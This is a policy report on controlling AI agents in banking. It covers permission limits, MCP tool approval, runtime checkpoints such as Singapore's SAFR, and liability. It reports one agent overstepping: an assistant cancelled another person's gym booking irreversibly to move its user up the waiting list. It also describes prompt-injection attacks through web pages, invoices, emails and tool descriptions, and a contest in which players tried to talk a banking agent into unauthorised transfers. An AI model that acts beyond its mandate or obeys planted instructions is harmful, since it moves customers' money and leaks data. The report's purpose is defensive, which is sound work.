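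A ban is hard to enforce when an agent with a password looks like its owner, and customers who find agents useful will be tempted to ignore the ban. NIST argues that the secure method also has to be the easy one. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for passwordless login, is looking at agent credentials linked to a user's identity, but the work is at an early stage. Some safer options already exist. American Express offers an authorised connection to Muse, Meta's agent, that lets customers grant, limit and withdraw access. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Google's Gemini has a read-only feature for tracking spending and that Anthropic launched a similar tool in November. Read-only access removes the risk of a wrong payment, although a leak could still expose years of transactions.

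### Hong Kong's Project SAGE and discussion paper

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) is looking at customers' agents and banks' own agents together. On 2 November 2026 it launched Project SAGE, short for "Securing Agentic Finance with Governance and Enablement". The Paypers lists four areas of work:

- uses of agents, including everyday payments, company treasury and payments between machines;
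- ways to verify an agent's identity and delegated authority, including KYA;
- standards that let agents and financial systems work together;
- legal questions, including governance, liability and consumer protection.

An expert group supports the project. ACN Newswire's *11 Financial Institutions Join HKMA Expert Group on Agentic Finance* (2026) lists its members as 11 financial institutions, seven technology providers, three professional firms and one academic. They include HSBC, Visa, Google Cloud and Tencent Cloud but no consumer organisation, which is a notable gap because the group will discuss who pays when a customer's agent goes wrong.

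The HKMA also issued a discussion paper seeking views on how banks should govern agents and assign responsibility for them. The paper imposes no duties. In October, The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking* listed the paper's three themes as "intent-anchored accountability", a registry of material AI agents and effective means of intervention.

Accountability anchored in intent would presumably mean comparing the agent's actions with what the user asked for. If a treasurer told an agent to keep at least HK$5 million in an account and the agent let the balance fall to HK$2 million, the recorded instruction would show that the agent had not followed it. A registry of material agents would list those whose failure could do serious harm, so that the bank or its supervisor knew which to watch. Intervention means that someone can step in while an agent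 is working.

By the launch in November, the HKMA was also asking whether Hong Kong needed a central register of trusted agents or an industry-wide KYA standard, according to The Standard (2026). Such a register would serve a different purpose from a list of material agents. An agent that moves billions between a bank's own accounts is material even if it never deals with another firm, while a shopping agent might need to be on the register even though its payments are small.

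The industry welcomed the paper, but smaller banks could struggle with model governance, according to *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026).

### A register, a shared protocol or each bank's own list

A central register would list approved agents. A shared protocol would standardise the information that agents send and leave each bank to judge it. Alternatively, each bank could keep its own list of agents it accepts.

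Separate lists quickly become expensive because each bank has to review every product. With 30 banks and 40 agent products, that would mean 1,200 reviews, compared with 40 for a central register. A protocol would need 70 implementations, one for each bank and one for each product, but every bank would still have to decide which agents it considered reliable.

| | Central register | Shared protocol | Each bank's own list |
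|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One review per product, plus an operator that someone has to fund | Every bank and developer builds it once | Every bank reviews every product |
| Privacy | The operator could learn where people bank if it answers a query for each request | Mandates may reveal customers' plans to the bank | Data stays with the bank, but customers may have to supply it to several |
| Single point of failure | An outage or a wrongly approved agent affects every bank | A design flaw or an issuer's stolen signing key affects many banks | Most errors affect one bank |
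| Cross-border use | Other countries have to recognise the register | Works wherever banks adopt compatible versions | Depends on each bank's reach and on local law |

Some of these weaknesses have technical remedies. A register could publish a signed list for banks to download, so that its operator would not see individual requests and a short outage would do little harm. But a bank using yesterday's copy might accept an agent that the register removed this morning. A protocol could let an agent disclose only the part of a mandate that the bank needs, such as the price limit without the destination, but the bank could not then check the rest.

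Banks' own lists also raise a competition problem. An agent that moves savings to whichever bank pays the most interest threatens a cheap source of funding, so a bank has a commercial reason to exclude it. Several US banks are restricting outside agents while building their own. A bank may have sound security reasons to refuse an agent, but outsiders would struggle to tell these from commercial ones.

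A shared protocol seems the best basis for verifying customers' agents, because they come from many developers and deal with banks in several countries. It could work alongside a small register of developers. Individual agents, some of which last only minutes, would carry credentials issued by their developers. Singapore and Hong Kong would still need to make their versions of the protocol compatible. Banks would also have to decide how to trace an incoming agent to an accountable person or firm, and how to check and keep the authorisation records they rely on. *Stephen T independent response*, a submission to the FSB, pointed out that the FSB's draft practices had not fully addressed these questions.

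### Who bears the loss

An agent cannot be legally responsible for a loss under existing US law, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes. The cost falls on the customer, the bank, the merchant or the company that provides the agent.

Large US banks have begun to make customers responsible for their agents' authority. Under terms from 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo treats an agent's instructions as if the customer had given and approved them, even when the agent exceeds its mandate, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*. The bank accepts no duty to check the agent's authority. Customers must withdraw that authority in time, keep proof that they did so and produce it on request, and they remain responsible until the bank has received notice. Wells Fargo says this is because customers can grant and withdraw authority outside its systems, where it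 cannot always see the change. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could prove they had told the agent to stop and the agent carried on anyway.

Citi's terms make customers responsible even if an outside AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked. The terms do not apply to the bank's own AI agents. These disclaimers hold only as far as the law allows. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, protects consumers from unauthorised payments unless the consumer gave another person the means of access and has not told the bank that the permission has ended. It is unclear whether an AI agent, or the company behind it, counts as such a person.

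Payment executives have suggested dividing the loss according to the mandate. Lukka (2026), in *BFSI Summit*, reports a proposal by Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, that customers could be responsible if they failed to set proper limits, and that the regulated firm behind the agent could be responsible if the agent exceeded clear limits. If an agent told to book a refundable flight bought a non-refundable ticket for $590, the customer would pay under Wells Fargo's terms, while the agent's provider would pay under Kamdar's approach. The second result seems fairer because the provider, unlike the customer, can improve the agent. But it requires a regulated provider with enough money to pay, and many agents may not have one.

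Dividing losses this way also depends on evidence. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, a problem a panel discussed in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Verifiable Intent, a framework developed by Mastercard and Google, records the user's original instruction and sends it through the payment network with the transaction, according to The Business Times' *大华银行首席财务官：不能“放任”人工智能代理处理客户的毕生积蓄* (2026). That record would settle the dispute over the $590 ticket. It would help much less if the customer had asked for "the best deal on running shoes", an example from Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, and then disliked the pair that arrived.

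Responsibility is clearer for banks' own agents than for their customers' agents. Hong Kong's financial secretary, Paul Chan, said on 2 November that an institution that deploys an AI agent must answer for what it does, Now Finance reports. In September, six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published principles that described the allocation of liability for customers' agents as unclear and inefficient. The banks also complained that disputes processes leave out some of the parties involved, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). It is also undecided who should bear the loss when a criminal tricks an agent into paying, a question that RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* raised in December.

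### What a verified identity cannot show

An agent can pass every identity check after someone has manipulated it. Suppose the customer's travel agent reads a web page where a fraudster has hidden an instruction to book through a fake seller. The agent has a genuine credential, the customer did ask for a flight, and the fake seller charges $580 for a ticket it describes as refundable. The signatures are valid and the payment appears to fall within the mandate.

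A precise mandate helps the bank catch some of these cases. If the customer had named three airlines, the bank could reject the unknown seller. The mandate also has to come from the customer in a form that the agent cannot change. If the agent writes the mandate after reading the fraudulent page, the bank will receive an accurate record of the wrong instruction. The customer could avoid this by approving the wording on their own device, which would sign it before the agent began its search.

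## Limiting permissions and tool access

The harm a manipulated agent can do depends on what the bank's systems allow, so each agent needs a written set of permissions based on least privilege. One industry template is the *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework*, a voluntary control written by members of the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS). It is part of FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of AI risks and remedies that reached its third version on 26 October.

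### A permission set for an invoice agent

The bank starts from no access and adds what each step of the task requires. An agent that pays suppliers has no need to see payroll or customers' accounts, so it gets access to neither. FINOS recommends keeping a table of what each type of agent may reach, with a business reason for every entry. For the invoice agent, the permissions might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

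| Permission | Setting | Where the bank enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Invoices in one inbox, open purchase orders, supplier names and reference numbers | Mail server, purchasing database, supplier register |
| Write | One queue of payment requests | Payment system |
| Payees | Suppliers that staff registered at least 30 days ago | Payment system |
| Amount | $5,000 a payment and $50,000 a day, and never more than the unpaid balance of the purchase order | Payment system |
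| Rate | 20 payments an hour | Payment system |
| Time | Weekdays from 08:00 to 18:00, with access ending after each run | Authorisation server and payment system |
| Never | Change supplier details, alter its own permissions, edit logs or approve a request it made | Each of the systems concerned |

The payment system pays requests that meet every limit and sends the rest to a member of staff.

The format of a request can also limit what an agent can do. Here the agent submits a supplier's reference number and an invoice number, and the payment system looks up the bank account in the register. A hidden instruction in an invoice to pay a different account then has little effect, because the request has no field for an account number. The purchase-order limit also catches many duplicate payments. If the agent has already paid a $300 order in full, no balance remains for a second payment. This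 check fails when one order covers several deliveries.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, advises that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a clerk who may approve payments of up to $2,000 should not be able to authorise an agent to pay $5,000.

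Permissions that nobody reviews tend to grow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber agencies in five countries, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks those permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, rewrites contracts and approves payments. The audit log looks normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's name. With the permissions in the table, the same attacker could not change contracts and could pay only existing suppliers, up to the daily cap.

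### Why the receiving system has to enforce the limits

If a bank writes these limits only into the agent's instructions, the model will probably follow them most of the time, but a sentence planted in an invoice can override them. As FINOS puts it, "A policy held only in the agent's prompt is guidance, not enforcement." IMDA adds that instructions tend to vary between users, whereas a bank can define a system-level control once and apply it to everyone.

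An agent can also break a rule without any attacker. SC Media describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system did not check who was allowed to cancel a reservation. The agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, which moved him from fourth to third, and it could not undo the cancellation. The commentary compares this to a brokerage that applies an order limit on the customer's screen but not on its servers, so an agent that sends orders directly to the server would bypass the limit.

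Banks can first check an agent's requests against its limits in the tool manager, the software that turns those requests into calls to other systems. FINOS counts such a check as enforcement only if the agent cannot alter, restart or bypass it. An agent that can run commands on its own computer may find another route to the payment system, so the payment system has to check the limits again.

The check has to cover the values in a request as well as its format, since requests for $400 and $400,000 can be equally well formed. It also has to run on every request. Otherwise, if staff suspend a supplier at 11:00, an agent that loaded the approved list at 09:00 could still pay that supplier at 11:05. Refusals should reveal little, because an agent that learns the exact limit can try again with an amount just below it.

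Many people outside banking want controls of this kind. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists a deterministic (fixed-rule) enforcement layer and least privilege across tools among the most repeated requests to NIST. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

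Fixed rules work for amounts, payees and hours, but less well for deciding whether an email reveals a trade secret. IMDA accepts that a model may be the better safeguard where a risk is hard to define in advance.

### A ceiling on the loss

The limits in the table let the bank calculate the most it could lose through payments if someone took control of the agent. Let L be the cap on each payment, r the number of payments the system allows per hour, T the hours until the bank detects the problem and stops the agent, and D the total cap for the period. Then:

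loss ≤ min(L × r × T, D)

If the attacker can make at most r payments per hour of at most L each, they can pay out at most L × r × T in T hours. With L = $5,000, r = 20 and T = 6, that is $5,000 × 20 × 6 = $600,000. If the payment system also refuses any payment that would take the total above D, and D = $50,000, the attacker can pay out at most $50,000.

Limiting the size of each payment gives little protection on its own, because an attacker can make many small payments. The total cap also makes the bank less dependent on fast detection. An attacker taking $100,000 an hour reaches the $50,000 cap after half an hour, so the loss is the same whether staff notice after one hour or six. Detection within the first half hour would reduce the loss further.

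A $50,000 daily cap limits losses to $50,000 only if the attack falls within a single cap period. If the cap resets at midnight and the agent can pay at night, an attacker who starts at 23:00 can take two days' allowances, or $100,000. Applying the cap to any rolling 24 hours prevents this, but an attack that goes unnoticed for ten days could still cost $500,000. The system must also count payments by all of the agent's sub-agents together. If 40 sub-agents each had their own $50,000 cap, the combined limit would be $2 million a day.

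The bound is a worst case in which every payment goes to the thief and the bank recovers nothing. It leaves out the list of approved payees, which would make theft harder. Genuine payments also count toward the cap, leaving less for an attacker. But an attacker who wanted to cause disruption could use up the cap early in the day and delay payments to real suppliers.

Several kinds of harm fall outside the formula:

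- **Data leaks.** An agent can copy 10,000 customer records without making a payment. Limits on how many records it can read per hour would help, but a single record can be enough to harm a customer.
- **Wrong records.** An agent that changes a supplier's account number causes losses later, when staff or other software pay the supplier. Those payments do not count towards the agent's cap.
- **Several agents acting together.** One agent might register a false supplier and another might pay it, with each staying within its own limits.

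The formula also works better for payments than for trading. Some derivatives can lose more than the firm paid for them, so capping the size of an order does not cap the loss.

### The Model Context Protocol and approved tools

Agents increasingly connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that Anthropic introduced. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools. When the agent's software connects, the server sends a list of each tool's name, description and required inputs. The model reads the list and chooses a tool, and the server passes the request to the system behind it. A bank can connect its supplier register once and make it available to any agent that supports MCP.

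*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguished tools that read or analyse data from "action" tools that change something, such as a file or an account balance. Action tools' share of use, estimated from downloads, rose from 27% to 65% over the period. Downloads do not show how often agents called the tools, and the study did not cover banks' private tools. Most of the tools were for software development, but Stein also found rapid growth in tools for financial transactions.

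General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, drove much of the increase. These tools can let an agent get around carefully set permissions. For example, a bank may give its agent a tool that only reads the supplier register, but if the agent also controls a browser where a clerk is logged in, it can change the register through the web page.

Connecting to a server also means trusting whoever wrote it. The model reads the tool descriptions, so an attacker can plant instructions in them. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and attackers may publish a malicious tool under a name similar to that of a real one. The agencies recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions and checking it regularly. The version matters because a tool that was safe when approved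 may behave differently after an update. IMDA recommends connecting only to trusted MCP servers, and notes that a bank can use the MCP layer to filter sensitive data and log requests. FINOS warns against relying on a server that the agent itself can start or configure.

Read and write functions should be separate tools with separate permissions. If a single "manage supplier" tool can both look up and change an account, the invoice agent can change accounts when it only needs to look them up. With two tools, the bank can give the agent only the lookup tool.

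### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An agent becomes much more dangerous when it can read private data, read text from outsiders and send information out. Suppose an agent handles supplier emails and can also search the bank's contracts. A fraudster emails to ask about a late payment and hides an instruction to include competing suppliers' prices in the reply. The agent finds the prices and sends them. The attack requires no stolen password, and the agent's permissions allow every step it takes.

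Removing any one of these elements stops the leak. Without access to contracts, the agent has nothing valuable to send. If it reads only text from trusted staff, the fraudster cannot instruct it. If it cannot send messages, the prices stay inside the bank. IMDA recommends tracing how untrusted data can move through a system, which helps a bank find such combinations before an attacker does.

A tool that seems only to read data can also leak it. For example, an agent that can open web pages can send data to an attacker by putting it in the address of a page it requests. The bank could restrict web access to a list of approved sites.

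The invoice agent needs all three elements to some extent, because it reads suppliers' messages, consults internal records and may have to answer queries. The bank can divide this work between two agents. The first reads the invoice and passes on only the supplier reference, the invoice number and the amount. It has no access to internal records and cannot send messages. The second matches those values to a purchase order without seeing the original document. Replies use fixed wording and go only to the address in the supplier register. The software between the two agents has to reject anything that is not a valid reference or number, or text planted in an invoice could reach the second agent.

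Another approach keeps private data away from the model. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data-privacy technology and supplied this account of its own system. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources approves the employee records the agent may use and a limit on the total bank transfer. Salaries and account numbers stay inside secure hardware. The agent receives only reference codes, and the hardware blocks any action the agent isn't authorised to take. This design protects the data even if the agent follows a planted instruction, but it wouldn't suit an agent that has to read the private text to do its job.

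### Segregation of duties

Banks have long required different people to request, approve and execute a payment, so that a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. A bank can lose this protection if it gives one agent every step. PYMNTS describes the danger of an agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments. Whoever controls such an agent can invent a supplier and pay it.

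Dividing a task among several agents can limit the permissions each one needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest roles such as an "Orchestrator" to coordinate the work, a "Reader" to gather information and an "Actuator" to carry out actions. They recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. They warn that a single compromised agent can exploit both the trust between agents and the consensus mechanism.

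Two agents checking each other give less assurance than two people because they are more likely to make the same mistake. Suppose each checker misses 10% of bad invoices. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1% of bad invoices. More generally, if each misses a share p and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 5.5%. If the agents always make the same mistakes, it is 10%, because the second agent catches nothing that the first missed.

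Stein points out that many agents run on the same underlying models, so a flaw in one model can affect every agent that uses it. Wording that persuades one agent to accept a false invoice may also persuade a second. People share blind spots too, and a tired supervisor may approve anything. But a fraudster who deceives one clerk usually has to do separate work to deceive another, and an employee who helps with a theft risks dismissal and prison, while an agent does not.

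A bank can make the second check more independent by using a different model and giving it different evidence. The checker might see the purchase order and delivery record but never the invoice text. The agents also need separate credentials and administrators, because one person who can reconfigure both can bypass the separation between them. Simple software that compares the order, delivery and amount may be a better second check than another agent, because planted text cannot change how it works. When a payment error would be serious, the person approving the payment should work from the bank's own records, not the agent's summary.

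### What the cyber agencies ask for

CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May. It wrote it with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance advises government, critical infrastructure and industry in general, and creates no duties for banks.

The main recommendation from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. For example, a bank that receives most invoices in one standard format might find that ordinary software can match them without an agent.

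A strict reading of the recommendation rules out an agent that pays suppliers, because payments are sensitive and hard to reverse. Yet the same document includes controls for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for them. One way to reconcile the two is to let the agent prepare payments and have a person release them. The small automatic payments in the table would go further than the agencies advise, unless the bank could show that the caps made the risk low. The guidance leaves that judgement to each organisation, which should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

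On permissions, the agencies want organisations to:

- grant only the access a task needs, and use short-lived credentials for privileged actions;
- check authority at each request;
- stop agents from changing their own privileges or writing to logs;
- separate high-risk agents from other systems;
- limit the rate at which agents use resources;
- extend access in stages, and withdraw it after failures.

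The guidance also recommends that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. It contains no payment limits or test thresholds, so a bank must set its own. It is most useful as a list of questions for a design review.

### Agents and tools from suppliers

A bank that buys an agent may not know which tools it contains, what access it needs or when its model changes. In March 2026 the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute proposed a voluntary "nutrition label" for this information and asked NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop it, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026). Every product would come with the same basic information for banks to use in their checks, and riskier or more complex products would need an additional layer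 of information.

A useful label for the invoice agent would list its tools and MCP servers, the access each one needs, the model and its version, where the agent's supplier stores data, and which logs the bank can see. The bank could compare this list with its own permission table. If the product required write access to the supplier register, the bank could ask why before signing the contract.

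A label has to be updated when the product changes. FINOS warns that providers may alter a model or its configuration without telling customers, so each label needs a date and a version number, and the contract should require notice of changes. Someone also has to check that the label is accurate, because a supplier that writes its own label has a reason to leave out unfavorable facts. If the scheme is voluntary, the least open suppliers can opt out.

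JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB in July, said that many practices for governing agents were still new and unevenly adopted. It suggested that policymakers expect suppliers to maintain minimum controls and give customers enough information. If even JPMorganChase wants policymakers' help to get this information, a small bank will have more trouble getting it. ICBA, which represents US community banks, asked NIST to emphasise "constrained deployments by default" in high-risk settings. Under that default, a small bank would receive a product with its riskier functions switched off and would have to choose to enable them.

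If a supplier cannot provide adequate controls or logs, IMDA advises firms to look for an alternative or reduce what the agent does, for example by blocking its access to sensitive data.

### Whether tight limits make agents useless

An agent that has to stop at every step saves little work, and FINOS concedes that overly restrictive privileges can make agents less effective. Staff may also work around bad limits, perhaps by lending the agent their own login, which would leave the bank worse off than a looser limit would.

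But many tasks need only narrow access. Suppose the bank receives 200 invoices a day, of which 180 are small and total $45,000. At 20 payments an hour, the agent can pay all 180 in nine hours without reaching the $50,000 cap. The agent can therefore handle 90% of the invoices within its limits, while staff handle the 20 large payments that could cause the greatest losses.

IMDA reports a similar division at Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. The agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A bank should not expect the same proportions, because the figures come from a company that sells such agents and mistakes in IT support are often easier to reverse than mistaken payments.

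Agents can also be useful without authority to act. At Bank of Singapore, part of OCBC, agents read tax returns, company reports and other documents and draft memos on the source of a client's wealth. They run only when a predefined workflow calls them, and staff check and approve the result. The bank built the system to reduce manual work and make the analysis more consistent.

The objection is stronger for open-ended work, because nobody can list in advance every document that an agent investigating a suspected fraud will need. A bank could give that agent wide read access but no way to send data out or move money, and let it request temporary further access, which a person would have to approve. For the invoice agent, the bank can start with low caps and raise them as evidence accumulates. Raising the daily cap from $50,000 to $100,000 would double the most that the bank could lose in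 a day. The head of accounts can weigh that added risk against the hours the higher cap would save.

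## Checking each action before it is carried out

An agent can make a mistaken payment while staying within its permissions. A runtime check is a software test of each action an agent proposes, run before the action is carried out. It can take recent events into account, such as a supplier changing its bank account the day before, and send doubtful cases to a person.

The most detailed design for finance is Singapore's Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which MAS and a group of firms published on 3 July 2026. HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa were among the eight industry members that helped write it, according to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), a post by a company that sells software for recording traffic between systems.

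SAFR is an industry paper, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it neither sets supervisory expectations nor anticipates future ones. Charltons Quantum's commentary *Singapore* still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, because earlier MAS frameworks also began as voluntary work with industry and later shaped supervision. That is a prediction, but SAFR is an obvious starting point for the further guidance that MAS plans to consult on.

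The white paper, as quoted in Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance*, argues that agents act too often and too fast for people to review every action. It also finds three gaps in current practice, according to Boksic's summary. Firms review models before launch and audit them afterwards, but do not check actions as agents take them. When an agent refers a decision to staff, they often get only an email or a dashboard flag, with no deadline and no record for auditors. Each firm has also built its own controls, which do not work with other firms' controls.

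### The path of a proposed action

SAFR puts a checkpoint between the agent and the systems it acts on. Before making a payment, for example, the agent submits a "governance envelope", which Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes as a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The envelope states the type of action and details such as the amount and the payee. It also contains an action trace, which lists the tools the agent has called, the data it has retrieved and the checks it has made.

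The checkpoint then matches the agent to its entry in a register before running any other test, and it stops unregistered agents at this step.

Next, the checkpoint retrieves the relevant rules from the controls repository, the firm's rulebook. The rules can come from company policy, regulation, the terms of a product or the user's mandate. Some have a definite answer, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit, while others require judgement, such as whether the evidence supports the action. According to SAFR, checks that require judgement are often probabilistic, meaning they estimate a likelihood and will sometimes be wrong.

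The disposition engine, the part that makes the decision, compares the proposed action with the rules and selects one of four outcomes:

- **Deny:** the action does not go ahead.
- **Escalate:** the action waits for a person's decision.
- **Auto-execute:** the action goes ahead without review.
- **Observe:** the action goes ahead, and the system flags it for monitoring.

"Observe" sounds cautious, but it does not hold anything back. It suits actions that the firm can undo.

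Finally, the audit log stores the envelope, the mandate, the rules the engine applied, the outcome and the reason for it, and the time each stage took. The system can add entries to the log but cannot edit them, and any tampering leaves a trace. The log covers refused actions as well as completed ones.

Firms can install the checkpoint in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. They can build or modify the agent to produce an envelope before each action, or place a gateway in front of an existing agent to intercept its calls to other systems. A gateway is easier to add to an agent bought from a supplier.

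### Setting the thresholds

Boksic lists five factors that SAFR uses to set the level of control: whether the firm can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is.

These tests can give conflicting results. Closing a customer's account may move no money but leave the customer unable to pay rent. A late report to a regulator may cost nothing on the day but lead to a penalty later. The test for unusual actions depends on a record of the agent's normal behaviour. A firm that has just started using an agent has no such record, so it would be sensible to escalate more of the agent's actions during the first few months.

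For reversibility and size, a firm can estimate when a human review is worth its cost. Let A be the amount of the payment, u the share of it that the firm could not recover, d the share of bad payments that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. If p is the probability that the payment is bad, a review saves p × d × u × A on average. It is worth doing when this exceeds c, or:

p > c ÷ (d × u × A)

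Suppose a review costs $30, the reviewer catches 80% of bad payments and the firm could not recover any of the money. A $240,000 payment is then worth reviewing if the chance that it is bad is above 1 in 6,400, while a $400 payment is worth reviewing only if that chance is above 9%. A transfer between two of the firm's own accounts is easy to reverse, so u is close to zero and a review is rarely worth $30. The formula covers only money, so the firm has to consider harm to customers and legal duties separately.

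### A routine transfer and a changed bank account

Consider an insurer with a treasury agent, which keeps enough cash in each of the insurer's accounts and pays its larger suppliers. The insurer has set these rules, with illustrative figures:

- Transfers of up to $500,000 between the insurer's own accounts go ahead.
- Supplier payments of up to $250,000 go ahead if they match an unpaid invoice.
- Any payment to an account whose details changed in the past 30 days needs a person's approval.
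- The checkpoint refuses everything else.

If two rules give different outcomes, the stricter one applies. One morning the agent proposes moving $150,000 into the payroll account. That afternoon it proposes paying $240,000 to a software supplier.

| Stage | $150,000 to the payroll account | $240,000 to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Salaries are due tomorrow; account balances and payroll total attached | Invoice is due on Friday; invoice, purchase order and supplier record attached |
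| Identity | Registered treasury agent | Registered treasury agent |
| Rules | Both accounts belong to the insurer; amount below $500,000 | Amount below $250,000 and invoice matches, but the supplier's account changed yesterday |
| Outcome | Auto-execute | Escalate, under the 30-day rule |
| Time | Under a second | Under a second for the check and 35 minutes for the review |
| Result | The money moves | The reviewer refuses the payment |

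A limit on size would have let the supplier payment through, because $240,000 is below $250,000. Only the change of account stops it.

The reviewer's screen shows the amount, the rule that stopped the payment, and the old and new account numbers. It also shows that the change came from an emailed request and that the last 11 payments went to the old account. If the reviewer doesn't answer by 16:00, the request lapses and no money moves. The email includes a phone number, but a fraudster might answer it, so the reviewer calls the number in the signed contract and learns that the supplier has not changed banks. The reviewer refuses the payment, and the log adds the reviewer's name, decision and reason to the agent's envelope.

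If the supplier had confirmed the change, the approval should have covered that payment only. Some finance chiefs tie each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, according to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*. Otherwise an agent could get approval for one payment and then submit another. The checkpoint should also rerun its rules just before the money leaves, because an account balance or a supplier record can change in 35 minutes.

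The insurer could use the "observe" outcome for a transfer that is permitted but unusual. If the agent moved $450,000 into the payroll account when it normally moves about $150,000, the transfer would go ahead and someone on the treasury team would review it that afternoon. If it was a mistake, they could move the money back.

### Where firms have tried SAFR

The white paper includes examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. They cover three areas of work:

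- In payments and treasury, agents carry out routine transactions within a mandate.
- In wealth management, they review documents and write structured assessments, which is meant to make compliance reviews faster and more consistent.
- In client engagement, they produce insights about clients and draft material for staff, within limits on content.

Only the agents in the first area move money. In the other two, the agent produces a document, and the firm has another chance to find an error before it affects a client.

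The public accounts of these trials give no measured results. MAS's announcement, reprinted in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), describes the benefits without figures, and the legal and press summaries add none. MAS says firms have "applied" the framework, while Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) says they have "tested" it, and neither says how much real money the agents handled. A bank deciding whether to adopt SAFR would want to know what share of bad actions the checkpoint stopped, how many good ones it blocked, and how much staff time the escalations took. MAS's managing director drew general lessons from the first phase in November. One, The Straits Times reports, was that instructions to an agent should specify which actions it can take and under what limits and conditions.

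In October, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reported that MAS had released an open-source reference implementation of the design through the Future of Finance Institute. Anyone can inspect and adapt this working code, which should make it cheaper for a small firm to experiment, although each firm still has to write its own rules and connect the software to its own systems.

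Making that connection may be the larger job. Boksic argues that the checkpoint needs a record of every request an agent sends, which many firms do not have. The argument helps sell Treblle's product, but it is plausible, especially for a bank whose agents share an account.

### Fixed rules and checks by another AI model

A firm can write its checks as fixed rules, or it can ask a second AI model to judge each action. With fixed rules, the same action always gets the same answer in the same circumstances. *Faramesh* (2026), a technical design for a layer that checks actions, achieves this by converting every action to a standard form and evaluating it against a given policy and state, which includes changing facts such as how much the agent has already paid today. An auditor with the same inputs can later repeat the decision and confirm that the system followed its rules.

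*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the best-documented test of fixed rules, a public contest with a $5,000 prize. Players tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. A leading language model talked with the players, and separate software checked each transfer the model requested. Uchibeke founded the company that develops this software, the Open Agent Passport.

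At the contest's easiest level, the rules allowed almost anything, and players succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts, or 74.6%. In 202 of those attempts, about a quarter, the model itself stopped the player by never requesting a transfer. At the hardest level, players made 879 attempts and none succeeded. In several sessions players convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the software still blocked it.

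The 0% does not show how well fixed rules separate bad payments from good ones. At the hardest level, the agent had no permitted actions and a spending limit of $0, so the software would have refused a genuine payment too. The result does show that the rules held after players had fooled the model, which is valuable, but a bank needs a check that blocks bad payments and allows good ones. The paper's comparison also leaves out the three levels in between. Players chose which levels to attempt, so the two groups may have differed in skill.

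Uchibeke argues that AI checkers can be fooled, as agents can, but did not test any. In the paper's example, an agent with a $100 limit requests a $500 charge, which a checking model might approve as an ordinary request. Simply comparing the two numbers is cheaper than giving the checking model the limit, and does not make mistakes.

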